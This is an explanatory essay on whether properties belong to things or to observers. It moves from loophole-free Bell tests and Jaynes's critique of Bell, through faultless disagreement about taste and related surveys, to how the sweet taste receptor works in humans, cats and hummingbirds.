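Clauser and Stuart Freedman first observed a violation of a Bell inequality in 1972, but for decades every experiment had at least one loophole. If the laboratories are too close together, a signal could carry Alice's setting to Bob's detector in time to affect his result. If the detectors miss most of the particles, the ones they catch may be a biased sample. A 1998 experiment in Innsbruck found S = 2.73 with settings chosen quickly and far apart, but its analysis had to leave out the many particles whose partners went undetected.

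Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both loopholes at once. They held two electrons in diamonds 1,280 metres apart on the Delft university campus. Each side chose its setting and finished its measurement within the 4.27 microseconds light takes to cover that distance. A third station signalled when a pair was ready, so the team could count every trial that followed a signal. In 220 hours of measurement, they recorded 245 trials and found S to be 2.42 ± 0.20. If local hidden causes were at work, the probability of a violation this large would be at most 0.039, even if the devices could remember earlier trials.

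That is fairly weak evidence on its own, but other groups soon supplied more. According to *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016), which describes a second run at Delft, two teams using photons reported violations within three months. In *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits* (2023), Storz, Schär and colleagues report more than a million trials with circuits 30 metres apart, which gave S = 2.0747 ± 0.0033. Their S is smaller than Delft's because the entanglement was less perfect. But any value above 2 counts against local hidden causes, and the probability of getting this one by luck is below 10⁻¹⁰⁸.

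The one remaining way to keep local causes is to reject the algebra's assumption that the choice of settings is independent of the answers the particles carry. *The road of quantum entanglement* (2026) recounts that in 2016 about 100,000 volunteers supplied the choices for 13 experiments in 12 laboratories. Someone can still suppose that a common cause in the distant past arranged both the volunteers' choices and the particles' answers. *Addressing Local Realism through Bell Tests at Colliders* (2025) lists this idea, called superdeterminism, as a loophole that always persists. It requires human brains, coin tosses and random-number generators all to match the particles perfectly in these experiments while seeming random everywhere else.

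### Jaynes's objection to Bell

Jaynes knew of the earlier experiments and thought that physicists had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. He objected to a step in Bell's own derivation. Let λ stand for the hidden causes, a and b for the two settings, and A and B for the two results. Bell assumed:

probability of A and B, given a, b and λ = (probability of A, given a and λ) × (probability of B, given b and λ)

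The general rule of probability multiplies the probability of A, given B as well as a, b and λ, by the probability of B given a, b and λ. Bell left B out of the first factor because a distant result can't influence A. Jaynes replied that a conditional probability need not express an influence, as in his example of the urn. Alice's result might change what she can infer about Bob's particle without affecting the particle.

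Jaynes was right about urns, but Bell's formula doesn't depend on the confusion he described. Gill illustrates this in *Time, Finite Statistics, and Bell's Fifth Position* with pairs of dice. In half the pairs, both dice have only the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and in the other half, both have only 4, 5 and 6. Someone sends one die of a pair to Amsterdam and the other to Baghdad. A 2 in Amsterdam shows that Baghdad's die must land on 3 or less, so Jaynes's point holds. But a person who already knows which kind of pair it is learns nothing more about Baghdad from the Amsterdam throw. In Bell's formula, λ includes everything in the particles' shared past that bears on the results, like the kind of dice. Leaving out the distant result once λ is given is a claim about physics, which is consistent with the general rule but doesn't follow from it. Potvin likewise argues that Jaynes's formula holds for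 any probabilities, while Bell's describes a particular kind of world.

A Bayesian can also derive the bound without this formula. There are sixteen possible lists of four answers, and each gives a total of +2 or −2. No matter how they divide their credence among the lists, the total they expect can't be more than 2.

*On Bell-Like Inequalities for Testing Local Realism* (2014) allows for a more generous reading of Jaynes, in which he saw that Bell had added a physical assumption and doubted that it expressed locality. *New Prospects for a Causally Local Formulation of Quantum Theory* (2024) supports that doubt, pointing out that Bell's formula also relies on a principle due to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. According to this principle, two correlated events that don't influence each other have a common cause, and are independent given that cause. Someone could reject the principle and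 keep the rule against faster-than-light influence, but this wouldn't help Jaynes, because it means accepting correlations that no hidden cause accounts for.

Jaynes also objected that Bell had left out time. A hidden cause might oscillate, so that the result depended on the exact interval between two measurements. Gill challenged anyone who believes this to program a computer for each laboratory and one for the source of the particles. The computers may exchange messages between trials and store all data from earlier trials. A coin toss decides each laboratory's setting, and during a trial neither laboratory's computer may receive the other's setting. In 15,000 trials, any such programs have a probability below 10⁻³² of reaching the quantum value.

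The physicist Steve Gull presented a similar theorem about separate computers at the conference where Jaynes gave his talk. Jaynes took it seriously and asked for a year to look for its hidden assumption, though Gill (2020) recalls the request as thirty years. Gill's paper, *Gull's theorem revisited*, fills a gap in Gull's outline of the proof, and the theorem stands.

### Keeping the causes

Even so, the experiments don't show that quantum events have no causes. In 1952 David Bohm published a theory in which they do have causes. Every particle always has an exact position, and ψ is a real wave that guides it. Two runs of the same experiment can turn out differently because the particles started in slightly different places. The uncertainty is all in the observer's mind, as it is with the covered coin, because nobody can know those places precisely enough to predict the result. Bohm's theory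 gives the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, including an S of 2.83.

The drawback is that a particle's motion can depend instantly on what someone does to its distant partner. Nobody can use this dependence to send a message, but it is hard to reconcile with relativity, in which there is no single fact about which of two distant events came first. Bell was willing to accept such influences, but Jaynes was not and mocked them as "psychokinesis".

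Hugh Everett's 1957 theory, now known as the many-worlds interpretation, has no chance in its laws either. The quantum state of the whole world changes deterministically, and every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch. Someone who knew the whole state would know what was going to happen. After the measurement, though, an observer who has not yet looked at the detector can be uncertain which branch they are in.

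Everett's theory needs no faster-than-light influence to coordinate the results of measurements, because in it measurements don't have single results. But it requires an immense number of branches, all equally real. It also has trouble explaining probability. If two results are both certain to occur, it is hard to see why a person should have a credence of 0.75 in one and 0.25 in the other. Everett's followers have tried to derive these numbers from principles of rational choice, and critics reply that accepting those principles already means assuming the numbers. Gill objects that the theory makes it an illusion that one thing happened and not another.

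Gill prefers to give up the four answers. He thinks that a measurement nobody performs has no result, and that the randomness of actual measurements is a basic feature of the world. Other physicists include chance in the laws themselves. Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber published a theory in 1986 in which quantum states collapse at random moments, at an average rate that the theory specifies. The rate gives the *objective chance* of a collapse, a probability that belongs to the physical set-up and doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

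### Does the quantum state describe a system or someone's information?

Another question is whether ψ itself belongs to the map or the territory. When Alice measures her particle, she assigns a new quantum state to Bob's that depends on which measurement she chose. Jaynes thought nothing had changed at Bob's end, so he concluded that two different quantum states can represent the same physical situation, just as two people with different information can have different credences about the same coin.

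Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph published a theorem in 2012 against the idea that quantum states are only information. Photons can be polarised vertically or diagonally. A diagonal filter lets through every diagonal photon, but also half of the vertical ones, and no other measurement can reliably tell the two kinds apart. If the two states are only information, this is easy to explain, because some photons prepared as vertical would be in exactly the same physical condition as some prepared as diagonal.

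Suppose this happens at least 10 per cent of the time with either preparation. A physicist now prepares two photons separately, each vertical or diagonal. In at least 1 per cent of runs, both photons are in conditions that fit either preparation, so those conditions don't reveal which of the four combinations the physicist prepared. Pusey, Barrett and Rudolph described a joint measurement with four possible results, each of which quantum mechanics forbids for a different combination. The device must give one of these results even in those runs, and the physicist may have prepared the combination for which that result is forbidden, so forbidden results must sometimes occur. If they never occur, as quantum mechanics predicts, then a photon's condition cannot fit both preparations 10 per cent of the time, and the same reasoning rules out any other figure above zero.

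The proof assumes that each photon has a physical condition that does not depend on what anyone knows about it, and that this condition determines how likely each measurement result is. It also assumes that photons prepared separately have independent conditions. Noise makes real devices occasionally give forbidden results, so experiments can only limit the overlap. In 2015 Martin Ringbauer and colleagues used single photons in a test that avoids the second assumption. They found that shared conditions could not fully explain why quantum states are hard to tell apart.

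QBists, whose name comes from "quantum Bayesianism", reject the first assumption. Stacey (2023), in *A Critical, But Hopefully Cordial, QBist Reply to Ballentine*, holds that a quantum state is simply a probability distribution expressing a person's credences about the consequences of their own actions. He agrees that Bell's argument works when every probability in it is a credence, and concludes that λ should be dropped. QBists follow Ramsey and de Finetti rather than Jaynes, so they don't think a physicist's data determine a single correct quantum state.

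QBism keeps all probability in the mind, but not in the way Jaynes wanted. The covered coin has already landed, but for a QBist a quantum measurement has no result to be ignorant of until it is made. QBism also offers little account of what an atom is doing when nobody acts on it. Jaynes wanted to know what really happens when an atom emits light, and he called a theory that can't describe this "an empty mathematical shell".

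Robert Spekkens's view is closer to Jaynes's. In 2007 he published a toy theory in which the simplest system is always in one of four conditions, and a person can learn at most which two it might be in. Someone who knows "1 or 2" and someone who knows "1 or 3" have different states of knowledge, yet the system may be in condition 1 in both cases. The theory reproduces many quantum effects, including the impossibility of copying an unknown state, but it can't reproduce violations of Bell's inequality. Spekkens still hopes to interpret quantum states as knowledge of something real, and thinks this will take new rules for both causation and inference. In 2020 he, David Schmid and John Selby published a framework for separating causation from inference, and took the word "omelette" in its title from Jaynes.

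### How chance guides credence

If some events have objective chances, there are two kinds of probability, and they need some connection. The philosopher David Lewis stated one in 1980 and named it the Principal Principle. A person who knows that the chance of a result is x, and has no evidence about the result except through its chance, should have a credence of x in it:

credence in A, given that the chance of A is x = x

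Suppose a physicist prepares an electron with its spin pointing up and measures it with a magnet tilted by 60°. Quantum mechanics gives a probability of 0.75 that the result will be +1. If this probability is an objective chance and the physicist knows it, the physicist's credence in +1 should also be 0.75. Now suppose the physicist can't remember whether the tilt was 60° or 90°, has a credence of 0.8 in 60°, and knows that the chance of +1 at 90° is 0.5. The credence in +1 should then be 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.70. This differs from the chance at either angle because it also reflects the physicist's uncertainty about the tilt.

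If the result is +1, the physicist's credence in a tilt of 60° rises to 0.60 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.86, and the credence in +1 for a second electron prepared the same way rises to about 0.71. The chance of +1 stays the same because the magnet has not moved. If a colleague has already seen the second result and says it was +1, the physicist's credence in that result should go to 1. Lewis called such evidence inadmissible, because it bears on the result directly rather than through the result's chance.

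On Lewis's view, past events have a chance of 0 or 1. The chance that the covered coin landed heads is therefore either 0 or 1, although 0.5 is still a reasonable credence.

### How much of Jaynes's claim survives

Jaynes was right that no experiment can prove that an event has no cause. Bohm's theory supplies a cause for every quantum result and passes every test that ordinary quantum mechanics passes. It would also be a fallacy to conclude that nothing determines when an atom decays merely because nobody knows what does.

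Bell's theorem gives physicists who believe in objective chance a better argument. Bell showed that if hidden causes were local and independent of the measurement settings, the correlations between results would stay within a certain limit, and experiments since 2015 have found correlations that exceed it. The hidden causes Jaynes hoped for were of this kind. Anyone who still believes that hidden causes fix each result must accept either instant influence at a distance or a very elaborate coincidence between the particles and the experimenters' choices of settings. Followers of Everett must accept that every result occurs. A physicist who rejects these alternatives and believes in chance instead may be wrong about the world, but has not mistaken ignorance for a fact about nature.

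## Whether attractiveness belongs to the thing admired

Attractiveness obviously depends partly on who is looking, but people can still forget this. In *Mind Projection Fallacy*, Yudkowsky discusses early science fiction magazine covers, which often showed an alien monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. A creature with a different evolutionary history would be very unlikely to desire a human being, and he notes that the monsters never went after men in torn shirts. He doubts that the artists reasoned that a monster would want a woman because all minds are alike. They probably never asked what the monster would want. They saw the woman as simply attractive, and the torn dress as making her more so.

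Yudkowsky argues that people instinctively make the mistake of treating attractiveness like height. Height is a *one-place property* because it depends only on the person measured, whereas attractiveness is a *two-place property* because it also depends on the admirer.

### Filling in the admirer

In Yudkowsky's essay *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, the artist is named Fred. He argues that the monster, Bloogah, can see that women have soft skin instead of slimy scales, and isn't stupid enough to prefer its own kind. The table shows how attractive each admirer finds two candidates. Three of the scores are Yudkowsky's, and the 0 is a safe guess about Fred.

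| Admirer | Woman | Slime mould |
|---|---|---|
| Fred | 5 | 0 |
| Bloogah | 0.01 | 3 |

The whole table is a function of two arguments, meaning a rule that needs two inputs before it returns a number. Someone who wants a score has to pick a row and a column. Suppose they pick Fred's row and stop there. They now have a rule that needs only one more input, and it returns 5 for the woman and 0 for the slime mould:

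attractiveness(Fred) = Fred's rule

Fred's rule(woman) = 5

Programmers call this step currying, after the mathematician Haskell Curry. Addition works the same way. It needs two numbers, but supplying only a 2 gives the rule "add 2", which turns 3 into 5 and 7 into 9.

We can also describe Fred and Bloogah as each using the word "attractive" for a different one-place function. One could write out Fred's function in terms of curves, skin and clothing, without mentioning Fred. Bloogah could learn it and work out that the woman scores 5, without wanting to kidnap her. The two descriptions are consistent because they contain the same four numbers. They differ in whether "attractive" means the whole table or the speaker's row.

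Thinking of the whole table reminds Fred that he needs Bloogah's row to predict what Bloogah will do. Thinking of a single row keeps him from the opposite mistake of concluding that, because attractiveness depends on the admirer, no judgment of the woman's attractiveness can be right or wrong. Whether she meets Fred's standard depends on what she is like, and he can misjudge that in poor light. If he later tires of torn dresses, he has switched to another rule, and she still scores 5 on the old one.

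Human admirers have much in common, so calling something attractive without saying to whom usually causes no problems. Similarly, people in the same car can say that the hotel is on the left without adding which way they are driving.

### Broccoli

"Broccoli tastes bad" fits the same kind of table, with tasters in the rows and foods in the columns. Two people may both find broccoli bitter while only one minds the bitterness, so the claim is about liking a flavour rather than the flavour itself.

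Suppose Ann says broccoli tastes bad and Ben says it doesn't. They seem to contradict each other, yet neither seems to have made a mistake. Philosophers call this *faultless disagreement*, and call words such as "tasty" and "fun" *predicates of personal taste*. By contrast, two drivers approaching a hotel from opposite directions wouldn't argue about whether it is on the left, because they would soon realise they were facing opposite ways.

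Max Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines it as a case in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither is at fault. He thinks most people accept that such cases exist. He also suggests that they may arise for probability, since two football fans who started with different credences could reasonably differ over whether Brazil will probably win the World Cup. But a short argument seems to show that faultless disagreement is impossible:

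1. Ann believes that broccoli tastes bad, and Ben believes that it does not.
2. Either broccoli tastes bad or it does not.
3. If it does, Ben's belief is not true. If it does not, Ann's belief is not true.
4. It is a mistake to believe something that is not true.
5. Therefore, either Ann or Ben has made a mistake.

### Where the argument might fail

Realists about taste accept the conclusion that Ann or Ben is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. This explains why Ann and Ben bother to argue, but not why people treat disagreements about taste so differently from other disagreements. Two people who disagree about how many chairs are in a room will count again, but if they disagree about whether sardines are tasty, they don't assume that one of them has slipped up. In his earlier work, the philosopher Crispin Wright offered a milder view, on which one of them has a false belief but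 has reasoned well and missed no evidence. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because it requires facts about tastiness that a fully informed person can get wrong without making any error in reasoning.

Contextualists reject the first step. On their view, Ann believes that broccoli tastes bad to her, Ben believes that it doesn't taste bad to him, and both are right. This is close to the idea that each speaker uses a different one-place function. But then Ann and Ben no longer seem to disagree. Kölbel imagines someone who believes on Monday that Matisse is better than Picasso, and also that they prefer Matisse. After looking at more paintings on Tuesday, they have changed their mind by Wednesday. They may now think that their Monday belief about the painters was false, but that the one about their own preference was true. A contextualist who equates the two beliefs has to say that both were true.

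Contextualists can reply that people may disagree without having conflicting beliefs. *It's common sense you don't need to believe to disagree* (2023) reports two studies in which English speakers described a clash of intentions as a disagreement, even though the people's beliefs did not clash. Ann and Ben might disagree in this sense if they were choosing what to cook together, but this is less clear if they eat separately. In *Denial and retraction* (2019), Zakkou suggests adding to contextualism what she calls the superiority approach. Roughly, a speaker also conveys that their own standard of taste is better, which gives a listener something to deny.

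Expressivists hold that Ann's remark expresses her dislike, much as pulling a face would. A. J. Ayer thought that judgements of value were neither true nor false, so making one could not involve believing something untrue. But he accepted that people cannot really dispute about values, so he too denied that there was a real disagreement. Simon Blackburn developed a version in which such judgements can contradict and entail each other. Kölbel points out that the argument can then do without the word "true". Its fourth step becomes the claim that if broccoli does not taste bad, it is a mistake to judge that it does. An expressivist who applies ordinary logic to these judgements will find that claim hard to reject.

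Relativists, including Kölbel, say that Ann and Ben disagree about a single claim, but that its truth depends on a standard of taste. On this view, the claim that broccoli tastes bad is true by Ann's standard and false by Ben's. Kölbel therefore changes the fourth step to say that it is a mistake to believe something that isn't true from one's own perspective. The linguist Peter Lasersohn proposed in 2005 that the truth of such sentences depends on a "judge", as the truth of "it is raining" depends on the time. John MacFarlane went further, arguing that the relevant standard belongs to whoever is assessing the claim, even if they assess it years later.

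The comparison with time also shows what is wrong with relativism. Someone who believes on Monday that it is raining does not disagree with someone who believes on Tuesday that it isn't, even though one accepts and the other rejects the same claim, because the truth of that claim varies with the day. Relativists say the truth of a claim about taste varies with the taster, so they have to explain why two tasters who differ over it do disagree. Ordinary disagreements sometimes give people a reason to reconsider, but Carter argues in *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* that the kind relativists describe never does. If Ann knows that broccoli tastes bad by her own standard, Ben's opinion has no bearing on whether her belief is correct.

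Miščević argues in *Predicates of Personal Taste* that faultless disagreement is a myth. Ordinary language lets people speak dogmatically about taste, in which case someone is wrong, or liberally, adding "for me, I mean", in which case they don't deeply disagree. This seems the most plausible account of Ann and Ben, because their words alone don't show which way they are speaking.

### What people say when asked

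Several researchers have asked ordinary people whether matters of taste have right answers. In *Experimental philosophy of aesthetics*, Cova describes a survey in which participants read about disagreements and chose the best description of each. The table gives the three most relevant answers.

| Disputed claim | One is right and the other wrong | Both are right, because it depends on the person or situation | There is no fact of the matter |
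|---|---|---|---|
| Mars is smaller than Jupiter | 97.2% | 0.9% | 0% |
| It is hard to run two miles without a break | 4.7% | 70.1% | 13.1% |
| This hamburger is tasty | 1.9% | 61.7% | 26.2% |
| The Mona Lisa is beautiful | 2.8% | 41.1% | 40.2% |

Most people treated the hamburger like the two-mile run, which is plainly hard for some runners and easy for others.

Many philosophers have expected beauty to be different. Kant wrote that a person who calls something beautiful demands that everyone else agree. Hume thought that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton was as absurd as saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. To find out whether most people agree, Cova, Olivola and colleagues asked 2,392 participants in 19 countries to name something very beautiful and imagine meeting someone who did not find it beautiful (*De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, 2019). Only 7 per cent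 said that just one of them would be correct, while 41 per cent said both would be and 52 per cent said neither would be. The share who thought just one would be correct ranged from 4.8 per cent in Europe to 22 per cent in South and Southeast Asia.

The question is flawed because someone who merely doesn't *find* a thing beautiful hasn't contradicted anyone. The survey about the Mona Lisa avoids this problem and got much the same result. People might also refuse to call someone "right" who has no good evidence, so Cova included the answer that there is a right answer but neither person can know it. For a dispute about whether Caesar ate soup on his 21st birthday, 45.8 per cent chose this option, compared with 2.8 per cent for the Mona Lisa.

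In one survey, 26 per cent of specialists in aesthetics called aesthetic value subjective, compared with 46 per cent of other philosophers. Cova and colleagues suggest that when these specialists say ordinary people think others should agree with them about beauty, they may be projecting their own attitudes on to everyone else.

But people do not treat all opinions about taste as equal. *De gustibus est disputandum* (2022) reports that most people distinguish good taste from bad. In *Arguing with experts*, Kaiser and Rudin (2021) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which Americans were more willing to say that both sides of a disagreement could be right when it was about blue cheese than when it was about chocolate. In their new experiment, participants who respected wine experts were more inclined to think someone was wrong when an expert contradicted a novice than when two experts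 disagreed. When nearly everyone likes a food, or when some tasters seem better qualified, people become more inclined to treat tastiness as a property of the food.

Other experiments test MacFarlane's theory by asking what happens when someone's taste changes. As a boy, MacFarlane told his mother that fish sticks were tasty. He no longer likes them, and he says he would now take the remark back. In *Predicates of personal taste*, Kneer (2021) gave people a similar story about a man called John, whose sister says either that his childhood remark was false or that he is required to take it back. People rated their agreement with her from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement), and the average was 2.24 for "false" and 2.77 for "required to take back". The results were similar for a man who had stopped liking salmon within a few weeks. These answers favour contextualism, on which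 the remark was true and stays true.

In *A Direction Effect on Taste Predicates*, Dinges and Zakkou (2020) got a more divided response by asking people what they themselves would say. Participants imagined telling a friend that a bubblegum called Yumble was or wasn't tasty, and then changing their minds. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to call their earlier remark true, and how likely they would be to call it false. Those who had come to like Yumble gave "false" an average of 54 and "true" 38. Those who had gone off it gave "true" 47 and "false" 43, too close to count as a preference. When the original remark was "I find Yumble tasty", people clearly preferred "true".

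Dinges and Zakkou conclude that "tasty" has both a contextualist and a relativist reading. In the table's terms, a person can check an old remark against the row they had then or the row they have now. Yudkowsky's two descriptions both seem to capture a way people use the word, and a single speaker may switch between them without noticing.

### Did the artist make a mistake?

If fewer than 2 per cent of people think that only one side can be right in a disagreement about a hamburger, few artists are likely to have seriously believed that attractiveness is like height. Readers of *2-Place and 1-Place Words* objected that the covers were meant to sell magazines to human buyers. One imagined Fred replying that his job depended on appealing to teenage boys. An artist who thought this way made no mistake, because he used his readers' row of the table, which was the right one for selling magazines.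 Another commenter was sure that people make this general kind of error all the time, but couldn't name a writer who had made Fred's mistake, except perhaps in the film *King Kong*.

Yudkowsky's two essays also describe different artists. The artist in *Mind Projection Fallacy* never thinks about the alien's preferences, while Fred, in the other essay, thinks about them and gets them wrong. If asked whether an alien would really want the woman, the first artist would probably say no, and Fred would say yes and defend his answer. Only Fred infers something from a false belief. If a fallacy has to be bad reasoning, as in Taliaferro's definition, the first artist hasn't committed one.

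Failing to think of the other person can still cause trouble. A host who loves blue cheese may serve nothing else and then, when the guests leave it on their plates, readily admit that tastes differ. The surveys can't show how often this happens, because their questions mention both people, which reminds participants that there are two points of view.

Clear examples of the fallacy are hard to find. The LessWrong discussion *Examples of the Mind Projection Fallacy?* began after a group of people tried to list some and came up with essentially two: confusing "I like this" with "this is good", and treating probability as a property of things. The person who started the discussion searched the site and found a few more, such as thinking that an object has a purpose even if no one gave it one. Commenters proposed others, such as seeing faces in mountains.

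In one test for young children, a puppet called Mary sees a sweet go into box A and leaves, and someone then moves the sweet to box B. When asked where Mary will look, very young children tend to say box B, where they know the sweet is. Unlike the magazine artist, they have been asked directly about someone else's point of view, but they still answer from their own. Foushee and Srinivasan (2017) found that children are also slow to accept that both sides can be right in a dispute about a word like "pretty".

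## Whether sugar is sweet in itself

Ann and Ben disagreed about whether broccoli tastes bad, but they would almost certainly agree that sugar is sweet, even if only one of them likes sweet things. Sweetness therefore seems more likely than tastiness to be a property of the food itself. But some people use sugar as an example of projection, arguing that it has only chemical properties, which the brain interprets as sweet. Biologists can now describe much of how sugar produces a sweet taste, so we can check how far this claim is right.

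### From a molecule to a taste

Table sugar is sucrose, a molecule made of a glucose ring joined to a fructose ring. Saliva dissolves it and carries it to the taste buds, where some cells have a protein on their surface that responds to sweet substances. This protein, the sweet receptor, has two halves, called TAS1R2 and TAS1R3. *Sweet and umami TAS1R receptors* (Cornut, Belloir and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts in each half. The first, outside the cell, is a pair of hinged lobes that can close like a Venus flytrap. The second is a stalk that connects the lobes to the third part, which crosses the cell's outer membrane seven times.

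When a sugar molecule enters the flytrap of TAS1R2, the lobes close. The movement passes down the stalk and through the membrane, and activates another protein inside the cell. According to *Miracle Berry as a Potential Supplement*, part of that protein then breaks away and switches on an enzyme. The enzyme makes a small messenger molecule, which leads to a release of calcium stored in the cell. The cell signals to a nerve fibre, which carries electrical pulses towards the brain.

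The pulses from sugar and vinegar are of the same kind, so the brain needs some other way to tell them apart. Hellekant (2024), in *Neuroscience of taste*, argues that the taste depends on which fibres are active. Recordings from single fibres in marmosets, rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees showed separate groups that roughly match human tastes such as sweet, sour and bitter. Carl Pfaffmann introduced a rival theory, that the brain identifies a taste from the pattern of activity across all the fibres. He had looked for a sweet group in cats, but hardly any of their fibres responded to sugar. Cats were a poor choice because, as geneticists discovered in 2005, they lack a working sweet receptor.

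Until 2025 nobody had seen the whole human receptor's structure. That year three teams published structures from cryo-electron microscopy, in which researchers fire electrons at frozen molecules and combine the images into a three-dimensional model. *The structure of human sweetness* (2025) shows the receptor bound to the artificial sweeteners sucralose and aspartame. The team needed three years and more than 150 preparations to get enough pure protein, according to *Scientists Map Tongue’s Sweet Sensor* from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. *Structural and functional characterization of human sweet taste receptor* (2025) compares the empty receptor with one bound to sucralose, which attaches only to TAS1R2.

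Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Structure and activation mechanism of human sweet taste receptor*, measured how far the flytrap closes. When it is empty, its lobes are open at 112°. Sucralose, a form of sucrose with some groups replaced by chlorine, folds into a U between the lobes and bonds to particular points on them. The angle narrows to 105° and then to 103°. At 103°, a loop of TAS1R2 pushes against TAS1R3, and the lower lobes of the two halves move about five ångströms apart, roughly the width of five hydrogen atoms. Advantame, a sweetener derived from aspartame, has a very different structure from a sugar and touches partly different points, but it closes the trap by the same amount.

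The other two teams didn't see the lower lobes move apart, so the last steps of activation remain uncertain. None of the three teams captured the receptor with ordinary sugar in it. Wang and colleagues infer that sucrose sits much as sucralose does, while Cornut and colleagues note that earlier experiments found sucrose and glucose binding to both halves. Even so, we can explain why the trap closes without mentioning sweetness, by the shape of a molecule and the electrical attraction between its atoms and those of the receptor.

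### Cats and hummingbirds

A cat and a person can lick the same sugar solution, and only the person will taste sweetness. *Cats and Carbohydrates* reports that cats cannot tell sugar water from plain water in a choice test. Their taste nerves respond to salty, sour and bitter substances but not to sugars. Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, looked for the cause in the genes for the two halves of the sweet receptor. The gene for TAS1R3 seemed intact and was active in the taste buds. The gene for TAS1R2 was missing 247 letters of DNA, which scrambles the instructions after the gap and makes them end early. The team found no sign that cells in taste tissue were reading this gene, despite trying more than 70 probes, and couldn't detect the protein. Six more cats, a tiger and a cheetah all had the same gap.

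This doesn't show that sugar lacks sweetness. Perhaps cats are missing a detector for something that is really there, just as a person with a cold can't smell the gas in a kitchen.

Hummingbirds make that idea harder to defend. They live largely on nectar, but Baldwin, Toda and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds*, found no gene for TAS1R2 in any of the bird genomes they searched. In cultured cells, they tested birds' savoury receptor, which pairs TAS1R3 with TAS1R1 instead of TAS1R2. The chicken and swift receptors responded to amino acids, the building blocks of protein. The hummingbird receptor also responded strongly to sucrose, glucose and fructose. By swapping pieces between species, they identified 19 changes that let a largely chicken version of TAS1R3 respond to sucrose when paired with the hummingbird's TAS1R1. *Synergism, Bifunctionality,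 and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* dates hummingbirds' response to sugars to at least 22 million years ago.

The birds mostly chose sweeteners that activate their receptor. Captive hummingbirds drank erythritol, which activates the receptor but has no food value for them, as readily as sucrose. They strongly preferred sucrose to aspartame, which does not activate it. Only three or four captive birds took part, but wild hummingbirds in the Santa Monica Mountains made the same choices. The exception was sucralose, which activates the receptor but made the birds shake their heads and spit, as they do with bitter plant chemicals. No one knows what the birds experience, and National Geographic points out that sweet and savoury might taste the same to them.

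Even so, humans group aspartame with sugar by taste, and hummingbirds do not. If sweetness were in substances the way gas is in a kitchen, one species would be wrong about aspartame, but it is hard to see what either has missed.

### Changing the tongue

Miracle fruit, a red West African berry, contains a tasteless protein called miraculin that makes sour food taste sweet for up to two hours. For *Flavor Alterations Associated with Miracle Fruit and Gymnema sylvestre* (2018), Hudson and colleagues had 97 people rate foods from 0 to 100 before and after eating the fruit. In a review of miracle fruit research, *Miracle Fruit, a Potential Taste-modifier to Improve Food Preferences* (2024), Diyapaththugama, Mulaw and colleagues report that the sweetness of lemon rose from 5 to 38 and its sourness fell from 47 to 13, while the sweetness of maple syrup barely changed, from 38 to 40. Even chicken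 sausages, included as a control, tasted sweeter afterwards, so expectation may account for some of the effect.

Expectation can't affect cells in a dish. *Intracellular acidification is required for full activation of the sweet taste receptor* (Sanematsu, Kitagawa and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments on cultured cells that were given the human sweet receptor. The cells did not respond to miraculin alone or to citric acid, the main acid in lemons. After a dose of miraculin, they responded to citric acid as they did to a sweetener. Cells with the mouse receptor did not, but cells that combined the human version of one part of the receptor, TAS1R2, with the mouse version of the other, TAS1R3, did. The researchers concluded that miraculin attaches to human TAS1R2 and stays inactive until acid is present.

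In marmosets, Hellekant found that miraculin increased the response of sweet fibres to acid but did not change the response of sour fibres. The tongue apparently still responds to the acid as sour, and the added sweetness masks some of the sourness later in taste processing.

The leaves of *Gymnema sylvestre*, a climbing plant, have the opposite effect. They contain gymnemic acids, which are known for abolishing the taste of sugar, though they don't always remove it completely. In *The effect of gymnema sylvestre extracts on the sweetness of eight sweeteners*, Frank, Mize and colleagues (1992) asked people to judge sweeteners at three strengths after rinsing with water, tea or the extract. The extract reduced sweetness by 77 per cent on average, and by about the same proportion for each sweetener, including sucrose and aspartame. Hellekant, however, cites recordings from a human taste nerve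 in which the response to sweetness disappeared entirely. Hudson and colleagues found that gymnema also reduced the sweetness that miracle fruit had given to sour food.

### What sweet things have in common

The substances that taste sweet to people are chemically very different. They include sugars, some amino acids, large plant proteins and heavy water, which is water with a heavier form of hydrogen. Lugduname, an artificial compound, is about 230,000 times as sweet as sucrose. According to *Molecular Dynamics Insights into TAS1R2 Transmembrane Domain Activation*, the sweet taste receptor has at least five places where such substances can act.

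| Substance | What it is | Where it acts on the receptor |
|---|---|---|
| Sucrose | Sugar | Flytraps of TAS1R2 and TAS1R3 |
| Aspartame | Sweetener made from two amino acids | Flytrap of TAS1R2 |
| Perillartine | Modified plant compound | Membrane part of TAS1R2 |
| Cyclamate | Synthetic sweetener | Membrane part of TAS1R3 |
| Brazzein | Protein of 54 amino acids | Stalk of TAS1R3 |

These five molecules belong together because each activates the human sweet receptor. A chemist who studied only the molecules would not put them in one group.

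### Galileo's feather and Locke's manna

Galileo denied that tastes are in objects long before anyone knew about taste receptors. In *The Assayer* (1623), he wrote that he could not think of a body without giving it a shape, a size, a place, and either motion or rest, but could easily think of one without making it bitter or sweet. He concluded that tastes, smells and colours are "mere names" as far as the object is concerned, and that they would vanish if there were no living creatures. He compared them to the tickling we feel when a feather is drawn across the upper lip, which nobody supposes is in the feather.

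Galileo's feather argument is better than his argument from what he could imagine, because bodies might have properties that he could imagine them without. He also guessed that tastes depend on the shape, number and speed of tiny particles entering the tongue, and he was right that shape matters. The amino acid D-tryptophan is sweet, but its mirror image L-tryptophan, the form found in proteins, isn't, even though it has the same atoms joined in the same order.

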